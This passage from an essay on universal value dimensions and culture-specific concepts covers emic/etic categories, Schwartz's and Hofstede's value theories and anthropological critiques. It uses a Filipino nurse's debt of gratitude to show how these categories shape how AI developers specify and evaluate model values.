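# Universal value dimensions and culture-specific value concepts in specifying AI values

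## Insider and outsider categories, and where AI developers use them

Developers of AI systems need categories of value to decide which values a system should act on and to test whether it does. Some researchers take these categories from dimensions they consider universal, such as individualism or respect for tradition, on which a person in any country can score higher or lower. Others start from concepts that one culture uses and another may lack. These researchers distinguish values from cultural knowledge. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) explains that values supply principles for judging, justifying and guiding behaviour, while facts about a culture do not. For example, an AI system might correctly describe what families in Manila eat at Christmas but not what family members think they owe each other.

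Suppose a nurse in Manila asks a chatbot: "My aunt paid for my training. Now a hospital in Dublin has offered me a job, and she wants me to stay. Do I have to?"

"Respect for tradition" measures how much weight the nurse gives to inherited custom. If custom has younger relatives stay near the elders who helped raise them, a person high on this dimension will lean towards Manila and a person low on it towards Dublin. The category is useful across cultures because a researcher can put a Filipino and a Norwegian on the same scale.

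Tagalog speakers have a different concept for the nurse's situation, *utang na loob*, literally a debt of one's inner self and usually translated as "debt of gratitude". A person who accepts help when in need owes this debt to the particular benefactor, and money alone does not cancel it. Someone using this concept would ask what the aunt gave up, and whether the nurse could honour the debt by supporting her from Dublin or by paying for a younger cousin's schooling. The concept sorts people differently from a category based on custom, because someone who cares little for custom can feel such a debt acutely, and someone who keeps every custom may owe this aunt nothing. It also leads to different advice. A reply based on custom would have the nurse weigh it against ambition, while one based on *utang na loob* would help her find a way to leave without seeming to forget what her aunt did.

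### Pike, Harris and Berry

A description is *emic* if it uses categories that members of a culture use themselves, and *etic* if it uses categories that an outside observer brings to compare cultures. The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined both words in the 1950s from the endings of "phonemic" and "phonetic".

English speakers pronounce the *p* in "pin" with a puff of breath and the *p* in "spin" without one. An instrument can register the difference, but few English speakers notice it, because no two English words differ by the puff alone. "Spin" with a puffed *p* sounds a little odd but is still the same word. In Thai, the puff distinguishes *phâa* ("cloth") from *pâa* ("aunt"). Phonetics classifies sounds by how the body produces them, which gives two *p* sounds in both languages. Phonemics classifies them by the differences that matter to speakers of one language, which gives one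 *p* in English and two in Thai. The anthropologist Marvin Harris (1976) explains the test for this in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*. If substituting one sound for the other produces a different word, the two sounds are separate phonemes in that language.

Pike wanted to extend this from speech to all behaviour. As Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) recount in *Emic and etic*, an etic study in Pike's sense begins with a classification the researcher has fixed in advance, much as phoneticians use one alphabet of sounds for every language. An emic study takes one culture at a time and looks for the differences that its members treat as significant, consciously or not. Pike's example was a pair of identical statements in a parliament, one made to promote a bill and the other to filibuster it. Nobody could tell from the transcript which was which. A monthly bank transfer from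 Dublin to Manila is similarly ambiguous, since it might be a gift, a wage or a debt repayment.

So an emic description is more than a record of what people say about themselves. Harris points to the word "paper", in which the first *p* has the puff and the second does not. A linguist cannot find out whether the two count as one sound in English by asking speakers to analyse their own speech. Similarly, asking Filipinos whether *utang na loob* is important to them yields only their opinion about a word. To learn the category, a researcher has to find out which cases people treat as alike and which as different.

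Pike saw the two standpoints as compatible. In his view, researchers approach an unfamiliar culture with etic categories and gradually replace them with emic ones, a process that could be complete in principle but probably never is in practice. According to Mostowlansky and Rota, he also held that scholars' etic categories amount to the emic categories of a scientific community. If he was right, "respect for tradition" is also an insider concept among psychologists.

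Harris rejected that conclusion and distinguished the terms by who judges whether a description is adequate. An emic description has to use distinctions that the actors themselves consider appropriate, while the community of scientific observers judges an etic one, whether or not the actors agree. In one of his cases, farmers in southern India told him that they fed male and female calves alike, and blamed the male calves' deaths on weakness. Mortality figures showed that male calves died significantly more often, in a region that had no use for male draught animals. Harris concluded that the farmers were culling them, and under his definition their denial does not count against the etic description.

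Two further points in Harris bear on value categories. He was astonished that colleagues took "emic" to mean "peculiar to one culture". A category that insiders use may well recur elsewhere, and only comparison can show whether it does. That *utang na loob* is a Filipino concept therefore does not establish that Japan or Ghana has nothing like it. He also observed that local informants can give etic descriptions, if they answer in the observer's categories. By that reasoning a questionnaire does not become emic because Filipinos fill it in. (Harris himself seems to have been more generous to opinion polls, which he treated as emic work because they record what people think. The usage in cross-cultural psychology depends on who supplied the categories.)

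Anthropologists had largely stopped using the pair as an analytical tool by the 1990s, but it survived in other fields. In psychology, Berry (1989), in *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, used it to reconcile two research traditions, the intensive study of a single culture and the comparison of many. His title names a sequence that he also turned into research steps:

- An *imposed etic* is a category that researchers developed in one culture and apply to another without testing whether it fits there. A tradition scale that somebody wrote in one country and merely translated into Tagalog would be an example.
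- An *emic* category is one that members of the culture themselves use and distinguish, as Tagalog speakers do with *utang na loob*.
- A *derived etic* is a category for comparison that researchers build from what independent local studies turn out to share. If separate studies in several countries each found a lasting personal debt for help in need, their common core could become one.

An imposed etic and a derived etic can have the same name and even the same wording, but they differ in what researchers did before using them.

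### Constructs, dimensions and factor analysis

Respect for tradition and a sense of debt are *constructs*, qualities that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from answers or behaviour. A *value dimension* is a scale of how much a person, country or AI model prioritises a value. The best-known sets of dimensions are Shalom Schwartz's circle of values and Geert Hofstede's country scores. Some constructs are hard to put on a scale. A psychologist could measure how strongly people feel debts of gratitude in general, but the score would leave out whom they feel indebted to, which is a large part of the concept.

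Many dimensions come out of *factor analysis*, a statistical method that explains correlations among many answers by a few underlying variables. Imagine a questionnaire that asks whether people should keep religious holidays, follow their grandparents' customs and marry as their parents wish. Respondents who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. Factor analysis treats this as the work of a hidden variable, the factor *f*. In the simplest case, with everything in standard units, the answer to question *i* is

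x_i = λ_i f + e_i

where the loading λ_i expresses how closely the answer follows the factor, and e_i is whatever else affects it. If these leftover parts are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between any two answers equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 give correlations of 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. The analyst works in the opposite direction, starting from the correlations and looking for a small number of factors that would reproduce them.

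Factor analysis relies on people to choose the survey questions and name the factors. The calculation produces a column of loadings for each factor, and a researcher reads the questions with the highest loadings and chooses a name such as "tradition". If no question concerns debts for past help, the analysis will produce no factor for such debts, however much the respondents care about them. Factor analysis can show that the answers to a set of questions are correlated, but not that the questionnaire covered what matters to the respondents.

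### Where the categories enter AI work

A *value specification* is a document, rule set or body of training data that states which values an AI system should act on. For example, *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic gives it a crucial role in training them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists largely of direct instructions to the model, with a chain of command for reconciling conflicting instructions, and commits the company to treating human safety and human rights as paramount. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a mixture of background values and explicit rules.

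The choice of category in such a text matters because a model told to respect users' traditions would answer the nurse differently from one told to take seriously the obligations that users recognise. Training data can also teach a model values that aren't written in the specification. If the people who grade sample answers consistently prefer those that put career first, the model learns to put career first too.

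An *evaluation* scores what the system does, and may score it against the specification itself. OpenAI built a set of tests that measure how often its models comply with the Model Spec, and found rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Such a score relies on the specification's categories, so if a specification doesn't distinguish between custom and personal debt, a model could comply with it perfectly and miss the difference every time.

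Other evaluations compare models with human populations, using categories that the researchers supply. Fenech-Borg (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, scored two models on individualism and on power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored as individualistic (1.21) and low in power distance (−1.05), while ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored as collectivistic (−0.89) and high in power distance (0.76). Both dimensions come from cross-cultural psychology, and neither covers the nurse's debt to one particular person. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) relies on Schwartz's theory and on the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national opinion surveys. It acknowledges that these instruments were designed for human minds, so the scales may miss features of a model's values that have no human counterpart.

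Developers can also use the same categories to specify a model's values and to evaluate them. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned survey questions into practical dilemmas because models often gave neutral or safety-minded replies to the original questions. They used the probabilities of possible answers to place the models on the two axes of the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. They then altered the models' internal activations to shift the models along the same axes. Across three open-source models and four target cultures, steering a model along one axis often moved it along the other too. A developer who used this method to make a model more traditional would be taking that goal from a survey axis, and might also change where the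 model falls between survival and self-expression.

Some evaluations favour one category of value without naming any. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) criticises multiple-choice tests that reduce culture to static facts or values, and argues that even apparently neutral tests contain cultural assumptions. The nurse's question, for example, could easily appear in a benchmark for career advice. A scoring rule that rewarded the model for telling her to put her own goals first would favour one set of values, even if nobody had labelled the item "cultural".

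### Four positions and three questions

Researchers disagree about where categories for these two purposes should come from. Defenders of universal value dimensions hold that people everywhere organise their values along the same few dimensions, so one set of scales can serve all cultures. Anthropological critics answer that a score on a scale leaves out the practices and situations that give a value its meaning. Indigenous psychologists want each culture's values defined in its own terms, and they draw their concepts and methods from the culture they study. That culture need not belong to an Indigenous people. Advocates of derived etics accept shared dimensions only if researchers have built them up from independent local studies.

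The four camps can easily misunderstand one another, because a "good" category may mean one that describes people accurately, one that allows comparison, or one that an AI system ought to follow. A category can meet one of these standards but not another. *Utang na loob* may describe a Tagalog speaker's reasoning exactly but offer no way to compare Manila with Oslo. Counting how often adults telephone their aunts would make it easy to compare the two cities, but would reveal very little about what anyone values.

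Whether an AI system ought to follow a value is a separate question from whether people hold it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes "Is" from "Ought" and places its own work, a comparison of how models reflect human values across cultures, under "Is". Even if Fenech-Borg's power-distance score for ERNIE Bot exactly matched Chinese survey results, that would not settle whether a chatbot in China should encourage deference to superiors. OpenAI's commitment to human rights does not depend on survey results either, so finding that a population ranked rights low would not refute it.

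If nine in ten Filipinos said the nurse should stay, that would help an AI system understand what her aunt expects and what harm leaving might do. The developer would still have to decide whether the system should urge the nurse to stay, report what most people around her think, or help her work out for herself what she owes.

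## The case for universal value dimensions

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives the fullest defence of universal dimensions. He claims that all people face the same few requirements of living and can recognise the goals that meet them, wherever they grow up. He also claims that these goals support and conflict with each other in the same pattern across cultures, though individuals and societies rank them differently. If he is right, the Filipino nurse and a Norwegian colleague disagree about priorities within one shared system.

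### Goals derived from the requirements of life

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. By this definition, security and independence are values, but thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. Honesty is also a value because it can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. "Nurses should finish their contracts" would be a norm because it concerns one kind of action.

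In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), Schwartz gives a practical reason for keeping situations out. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart had divided survey respondents into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by asking which goals their country should put first. One of the materialist options was fighting rising prices. When researchers replaced it with creating more jobs, the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs option yielded more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option yielded more when inflation was high, because answers to questions tied to current conditions partly reflect those conditions.

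Schwartz derives the basic human goals from three requirements: people have bodily needs, they must coordinate with one another, and their groups must function and survive. Conformity serves coordination and group survival, because both suffer if nobody restrains impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and from the autonomy that interaction requires. Universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, emerges in Schwartz's account once people deal with outsiders, see that groups depend on each other, and notice that natural resources are scarce.

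The derivation can also exclude a goal. Schwartz considered an eleventh value, spirituality, covering inner harmony and meaning in life, and put four items into his survey to detect it. He doubted whether it followed from the three requirements, and therefore whether people everywhere would recognise it. But the requirements constrain the list only loosely. Groups' need to survive does not settle whether conformity and tradition are two values or one, and another theorist could derive eight or twelve goals from the same premises, so the list also depends heavily on the data.

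The table lists the ten values, the requirements Schwartz traced them to, and the narrower values he and his colleagues later divided them into.

| Value | Goal | Requirements | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Coordination, group | Dominance; resources |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Coordination, group | (undivided) |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Body | (undivided) |
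| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Body | (undivided) |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Body, coordination | Thought; action |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Body, group | Tolerance; concern; nature |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Body, coordination, group | Caring; dependability |
| Conformity | Restraint of what would upset others or break norms | Coordination, group | Interpersonal; rules |
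| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Group | (undivided) |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Body, coordination, group | Societal; personal |

### The circle

The theory also describes how the goals interact. A nurse who works hard for promotion has less time for colleagues who need help, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. Someone eager for novelty will find inherited customs confining, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. Benevolence and conformity are compatible, because both involve behaving in ways that people close to us approve of. Schwartz used such pairs to arrange the values in a circle, following the order of the table, with the last value, security, next to the first, power. A person can often pursue neighbouring values in a single action, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

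Two oppositions summarise the circle. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (conformity, tradition and security), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism lies between openness and self-enhancement. The nurse's choice involves both oppositions. Taking the job in Dublin would express self-direction and perhaps achievement, while staying could express tradition or conformity. She could show benevolence towards her aunt from either city.

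Arranging values in a circle allows predictions that a list would not. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, gives the example of religiosity, which correlates most positively with tradition. The correlation usually falls in both directions round the circle to its lowest point at hedonism. If religiosity correlated positively with tradition and stimulation but not with the values between them, that would count against the theory. However, Schwartz takes such deviations as a sign that several motives are at work, which makes the theory harder to refute.

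He also compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which one hue shades into the next. The boundaries between values are a matter of convenience, so they can be redrawn, as Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) did in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. Several of the ten values had covered more than one thing, so the questions for a single value correlated weakly with each other and overlapped with neighbouring values. Security, for example, covered both personal safety and the security of society. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society tended to expect harm from immigration, but concern for personal safety did not predict that expectation.

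The researchers looked for separate components in the ten definitions and checked them against maps of answers from 344 samples in 83 countries. They ended with 19 values, two of which lie on boundaries between the original ten. Humility sits between benevolence and conformity, and some of the old tradition questions had been about humility. Face, the concern to protect one's public image and avoid humiliation, sits between power and security. A researcher who needs less detail can merge the 19 back into ten values or four.

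### One question and its score

*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) presents the newest version of the questionnaire, a set of 20 short portraits for the European Social Survey. The one for tradition begins, "It is important to this person to follow traditions", and adds that these might be cultural, family or religious. Respondents choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". They never have to name their own values. Schwartz assumes that people who cannot state their values in the abstract can still recognise them in somebody else.

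Items that leave out the situation can confuse respondents. When researchers tested the new items on 21 people in Germany, including refugees from Ukraine, one comment was that traditions did not matter at the moment because they were living in a foreign culture. Some of the Ukrainians asked whether they should answer as they would have before the war. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions. This tells people how to answer, but it fits poorly with the idea that a value is a goal that holds in every situation.

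For many analyses researchers then *centre* the answers on each person's own mean. If x_iv is person i's rating of value v, from 1 for "not like me at all" to 6 for "very much like me", and m_i is the mean of all that person's ratings, the centred score is

c_iv = x_iv − m_i

Suppose the nurse gives tradition a 5 and her ratings average 5.2, while her Norwegian colleague gives it a 4 and averages 3.4. Subtracting each person's average from their rating gives the nurse a score of −0.2 and her colleague +0.6. Tradition is therefore a higher priority for the colleague, although the nurse rated it higher.

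Some people rate nearly every value at the top of the scale, and centring corrects for this. Schwartz also centres scores because, in his theory, people act on trade-offs between values. Going to church might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but at the expense of pleasure, stimulation and self-direction. How much someone cares about tradition therefore predicts little about their behaviour unless we also know how much they care about the competing values.

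Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, point out that a person who rates every value low may not live by values very much, and that centred scores would hide this. Centring also changes results. In a meta-analysis they discuss, power values correlated −0.57 with agreeableness on centred scores and only −0.25 on raw ones.

Centring makes the correlations between values negative on average, but that alone would not put tradition opposite stimulation in the circle. If a questionnaire has equally many questions for each value, a person's centred scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value must come with lower scores on others. For ten values with equal spread, this makes the average correlation between two of them −1/9, whether or not any of them conflict. Borg and Bardi also recovered the circle from uncentred ratings, in samples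 that included Iranian students and a cross-section of the British public, although centring made the circle rounder.

### The study of 49 cultural groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) is the main test of the 19 values. It analysed answers from 53,472 people across the 49 groups to a questionnaire with three items for each value, which they completed in 32 language versions.

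Schwartz and Cieciuch first checked reliability, meaning how closely the answers to a value's three items agree. They set the threshold at a coefficient of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. Fifteen of the 19 values met it in at least 41 groups. The freedom to cultivate one's own ideas met it in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in only 16 and humility in only 4. Humility's weak result may be due more to the concept than to culture, since they suspect that a few similar questions cannot capture a value with two quite different motives, concern for others and compliance.

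To test the circle, they used multidimensional scaling, which places values close together on a map if people who favour one tend to favour the other. With all 49 groups pooled and equally weighted, the 19 values came out in exactly the predicted order. This is the strongest single result in favour of universal dimensions, because Schwartz had derived the basic order from an argument about which goals conflict, and it reappeared in answers that dozens of independent research teams had collected.

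A pooled map can hide groups that do not fit, so the researchers also compared each group's map with the common one. All 49 matched on the dimension that separates personal from social goals, and 40 matched on the dimension that separates growth from self-protection. On the second dimension, Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below the level at which statisticians would call two maps similar. The Philippines, the nurse's own country, fit the universal scheme worst of all the groups. It was the only one to miss the standard on both dimensions when the researchers merged the 19 values back into ten, and it had the fewest reliably measured values, 12 of 19.

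Schwartz and Cieciuch link the poorer fits to economic and social development. The match on the growth dimension correlated 0.48 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, and they suggest that richer societies give people more autonomy to pursue personal growth. On self-interest, they speculate that people living with scarcity have less reason to distinguish wealth from dominance or success. The study cannot rule out the possibility that the questions simply suited prosperous, highly educated populations better, which would produce the same correlation.

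The samples matter for the same reason. Schwartz and Cieciuch describe most of the groups as convenience samples. In 19 of the 49 groups, the mean age was below 25. The Vietnamese respondents averaged 20.3 years and the Georgians 19.4, with little variation, which suggests they were recruited from university classes. Ghana and South Africa were the only African countries, and respondents in both answered in English. An English-speaking Ghanaian aged about 23 has probably spent many years in schools where words like "ambition" and "tolerance" are familiar, and may be a poor guide to the values of a farmer who speaks only Twi. Schwartz's 1994 article also relied mainly on educated people. Of its 97 samples, 41 were schoolteachers and 42 were university students, and he limited his conclusions to contemporary literate cultures.

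The answers did not justify comparing average scores between groups, because the questionnaire lacked the strictest form of measurement invariance. Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group. Researchers can still compare how each group ranks the values. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism generally ranked highest, and tradition and power lowest.

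### Values that the questions leave out

Schwartz invited local researchers in 18 countries to add values that mattered in their culture, in case his questionnaire had missed any. His team decided in advance which of the ten types each addition belonged to. He reports that the added items correlated as expected with the standard items for those types, and that the maps showed no large empty regions. This is good evidence that the questionnaire didn't miss a broad area of values, but weaker evidence that the ten types capture everything the added items meant. An item can correlate well with conformity and still contain something that "conformity" leaves out.

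Geert Hofstede, the Dutch psychologist behind the best-known country scores, found that his own survey was incomplete. He built his dimensions from more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM had collected from its employees around the world, on topics such as salary, job security and relations with the boss. In *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls that he first tried to analyse differences between individuals, and struggled for a long time before he found that the data made more sense as country averages. According to the Geert Hofstede exhibition, a website on his life and work, secretaries and engineers answered differently, but ranking countries by either group's answers gave the same order.

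Hofstede then used factor analysis to find groups of questions whose country averages rose and fell together, and treated each group as a dimension. High power distance means wanting a boss one can respect and caring little about being consulted on decisions. High individualism means wanting interesting work and caring little whether family and friends respect the job. The other two original dimensions were uncertainty avoidance, which concerns anxiety about unclear situations, and masculinity versus femininity, which contrasts valuing pay and recognition with valuing pleasant working relationships.

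A dimension of this kind can exist between countries without existing between people. Imagine three countries whose averages on two questions are 2 and 2, 3 and 3, and 4 and 4, while inside each country the answers to the two questions are unrelated. The averages line up perfectly. Yet anyone who already knows which country a person comes from learns nothing about that person's second answer from the first. Schwartz judged Hofstede's scales unsuitable for the European Social Survey partly because they distinguish national cultures and not individuals. (Anthropologists have objected to more than that, including the use of one company's staff to represent whole nations.)

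In the 1980s, Michael Bond, a Canadian psychologist in Hong Kong, designed a values survey with Chinese colleagues and gave it to students in 23 countries. The country averages again produced four dimensions, three of which correlated with Hofstede's. The fourth set thrift and perseverance against tradition, and Hofstede later added it to his model as long-term orientation. Uncertainty avoidance did not appear. In a 2014 lecture, *The Nationality of Theories*, Hofstede explained that each survey had missed a dimension because it lacked the relevant questions. The three matches support universality because people in another culture wrote the questionnaire. The mismatch shows that a set of dimensions can look complete for years only because everyone uses the same questions.

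### The two axes of the World Values Survey

Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel also compared countries, but they used national surveys of the public and only two axes. In their factor analysis of ten survey indicators, two factors accounted for more than 70% of the variation between countries. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin.

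This second axis describes the nurse's problem almost exactly. A society near the survival end would expect her to consult the family before leaving, and one near the self-expression end would expect her to decide for herself.

According to the World Values Survey, countries have kept much the same relative positions since the early 1980s. This stability is evidence that the axes measure something lasting. As people become richer and better educated and have fewer children, countries also tend to move together towards secular and self-expressive values. The organisation calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression". "Progression" is a moral judgement, and a developer can use the axes without accepting it.

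### Evidence from ethnography

All these dimensions depend on questionnaires. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse instead used ethnographies to test morality-as-cooperation, a theory that treats moral rules as solutions to recurring problems of living together. The theory implies that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting what others already possess.

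The researchers searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages in which one of these behaviours came with a moral judgement. In 961 of 962 cases the judgement was favourable. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft as a show of dominance. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, in every region of the world.

Coding such passages by hand is slow, so for *Moral Universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours. They used software to count these words in ethnographic writing about another 196 societies, bringing the total to 256. They again found most of the seven behaviours in most societies.

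These studies cover many communities that no values survey has included, among them some without writing, and so fill part of the gap that Schwartz acknowledged. But they depend on ethnographers' descriptions, mostly in English, and a word count can show that a text discusses debt without showing who owes what to whom. They also cover only approval, so they don't show whether bravery or deference comes first when a superior gives a foolish order, even though approval of both is nearly universal. Curry and his colleagues, like Schwartz, expect societies to differ in such rankings.

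The universal schemes also disagree on how to divide up values. In Curry's theory, returning favours is one of seven basic kinds of moral behaviour. In Schwartz's original survey, it was a single item, "reciprocation of favors", under security. The 20-item scale of 2025 has no question about it. A universalist can reasonably see *utang na loob* as a local form of something that people recognise everywhere, but the schemes differ on which universal scale the nurse's debt belongs on.

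### Why AI developers might use them

One advantage of universal dimensions for AI developers is that there are few of them. Schwartz observed that the number of specific values one could study is almost infinite, and that a limited set that people in many groups recognise has practical advantages. A developer could summarise a model's priorities in 19 numbers, or in four, and check whether a new version had shifted towards conformity. Centring the scores, by subtracting the model's average rating from each one, would also be useful, because a chatbot that agrees with almost every statement would otherwise appear to value everything.

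Researchers can also put the same questions to different models and to people. They already place models on scales from cross-cultural psychology, as in the tests on GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot. Schwartz's values suit this better than Hofstede's dimensions, which describe averages over many people in a country, because a single model is not like a country or an average of its citizens. Even with Schwartz's values, the 49-group study gives more support to comparing rankings than to comparing averages. "This model ranks tradition last, and most of the groups rank it nearly last" would be a safer finding than "this model is half a point less traditional than Vietnam".

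A third advantage is that the circle makes trade-offs easier to find. A value specification might include one instruction to respect users' traditions and another to encourage independent choices. Each sounds reasonable alone, but the two values lie on opposite sides of the circle, and they conflict in the nurse's question. A developer who checked every instruction against its opposites would find such conflicts before users did, and could write down which instruction should take priority and when. Testers could also use the circle to predict the side effects of training. If a model's values are organised like those of humans, training it to give more weight to tradition should also raise conformity and lower stimulation.

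Finally, universal dimensions can reveal gaps in lists of values that were drawn up without a systematic basis. Schwartz and Cieciuch describe earlier catalogues of values, even famous ones, as more or less arbitrary, and many lists of principles for AI have no stronger basis. The list "helpful, honest and fair", for example, covers only one part of Schwartz's circle, because helpfulness and honesty belong to benevolence and fairness to universalism. Some of the gaps are desirable, since few people want a chatbot that seeks power. But if the list also guides how the model interprets what users care about, the omission of tradition, security and face may lead the model to treat a user's fear of humiliating her family as merely an obstacle to her career.

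## The anthropological case against value dimensions

Anthropologists once searched for value dimensions. From 1949 to 1954, some forty researchers led by Clyde Kluckhohn of Harvard studied five neighbouring communities in New Mexico: Navajo, Zuñi, Mexican Americans, Mormons and Texans. The communities shared an environment and felt the same influences from the wider United States, so neither factor could easily explain why their values differed. According to Gilkeson's *Clyde Kluckhohn and the New Anthropology* (2009), Kluckhohn wanted the project to produce a unified theory of values and a common set of methods. In *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization*, he wrote that researchers could study values by the same methods as any other empirical matter.

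The project's best-known theory came from Florence Kluckhohn, who was married to Clyde, and the social psychologist Fred Strodtbeck. They argued that every culture must answer the same few questions. LibreTexts' *Value Orientations Theory* lists five, about human nature, the natural world, time, human activity and social relations. Each question has a small number of possible answers, which cultures rank differently. On social relations, for example, people may look first to their elders, to their equals or to themselves.

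This resembles Schwartz's later argument from the requirements of life, but it did not catch on among anthropologists. According to Gilkeson, the project produced more than sixty books and articles but not the theory or the methods, and scholars forgot it soon after Clyde Kluckhohn died in 1960. In his last years Kluckhohn looked without success for a cultural equivalent of the phoneme, a basic unit that would let anthropologists compare cultures as linguists compare languages.

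One obstacle was that nobody could establish how many values a description of the Zuñi needed, or whether the same list would work for the Texans. The French anthropologist Louis Dumont thought the researchers had also failed to explain how the values within a culture are related. In India, he argued, purity ranks above power, so the Brahman stands above the king, but in political matters the order reverses. The question of which matters more therefore has no single answer unless the context is specified. Schwartz's circle explains how values are related, but it cannot represent Dumont's reversals because Schwartz defines a value as a goal that keeps its importance across situations.

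Dumont and some others kept studying values, but most anthropologists turned to other subjects. Many came to doubt that a researcher could separate a value from the events in which people act on it.

### Thick description

Clifford Geertz, an American anthropologist, gave this doubt its best-known form in 1973, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each rapidly close one eye. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink, and may practise at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. Geertz called an account of the movement alone a *thin description*. A *thick description* explains what the movement means to the people involved, which requires knowing that winking is a signal there, who shares the secret and what happened before.

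Suppose the nurse tells her aunt about Dublin and the aunt replies, "Bahala ka." The Tagalog phrase means "it's up to you", and it can be a blessing or a warning, depending on the tone and their history. If the nurse later rates the importance of tradition as 5 out of 6, her rating won't show whether she heard a blessing or a warning, or what she thinks she owes in return.

Geertz accepted that culture guides behaviour. He once compared it to a computer program, and Hofstede wrote of "mental programs", but they disagreed about how to find out what these programs contain. Hofstede inferred it from the averages of many short answers, while Geertz wanted to interpret a few events at length.

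Thick description has its own weaknesses. Two ethnographers might disagree about the aunt's tone, with no agreed way to settle it. Even a perfect account of this conversation would not show how many other Filipino nurses feel the same debt. Thick description also doesn't rule out shared values. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse found evidence for seven widely approved kinds of behaviour in ethnographers' own writings, and several of those ethnographers had presumably set out to show what was distinctive about the people they lived with.

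### Bounded and coherent cultures

Geertz still wrote about cultures as wholes that an outsider could learn to read. Lila Abu-Lughod, who did fieldwork among Bedouin families in Egypt, objected to this in her 1991 essay *Writing Against Culture*. The statement "the Bedouin value honour" makes people who quarrel, change their minds and marry outsiders seem to agree with one another, and seem more different from the reader than they are. Abu-Lughod wanted ethnographers to write about particular people and what happened to them.

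The nurse probably has former classmates in Dublin already, and she may have cousins who think the older generation invokes *utang na loob* to get its way. A chatbot that told her "in Filipino culture you would be expected to stay" would be presenting the aunt's side of a family argument as a fact about the Philippines.

Disagreement within a culture is as much a problem for indigenous psychologists as for Hofstede, because "the Filipino concept of debt" also suggests that Filipinos agree about it. Survey researchers can partly address this by reporting the spread of opinion as well as the average. A finding that 60% of respondents agree and 40% do not represents disagreement better than a sentence beginning "Filipinos believe". The problem returns when someone uses only the average.

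### Whether a nation is a culture

Hofstede's country scores attracted the most detailed criticism. In *Hofstede Never Studied Culture* (2003), the accounting scholar Rachel Baskerville objected that he had treated nations as cultures. The Philippines has well over a hundred languages, but Hofstede gives it a single power distance score, which covers both Catholics in Manila and Muslims in Mindanao.

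Hofstede replied to her in *What is culture?* (2003), but he had already conceded much of the point in *Dimensions do not exist* (2002). There he agreed that nations are not the best units for studying cultures, but defended using them because they are usually the only units available for comparison and are "better than nothing".

That is a reasonable defence of a table of averages, particularly for the 1970s. Researchers today can often group respondents by language, region or religion and check whether national borders matter more. The defence is much weaker when somebody uses the table to make a decision about particular people. The management scholar Brendan McSweeney repeats one such case in *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013). The chairman of DaimlerChrysler reportedly decided against a Japanese manager for a plant in India because "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" did not go together,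 although most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

### Whether IBM's staff can stand for a nation

McSweeney opened the argument in 2002 with a long attack on Hofstede's data. One complaint was that employees of a single American company cannot represent a country. Hofstede answered that they didn't need to, because he was measuring differences between countries, and similar groups from each country are enough for that.

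His reasoning is easier to follow in symbols. Let N_1 and N_2 be the average scores of two national populations, and let k be the amount by which IBM's staff differ from their compatriots. Comparing the two groups of staff gives

(N_1 + k) − (N_2 + k) = N_1 − N_2

The peculiarity of working for IBM (k) cancels out of a comparison between two countries only if it is the same in both. If IBM hired from the ordinary middle class in one country and from a small English-speaking elite in the other, part of the "national" difference would come from recruitment.

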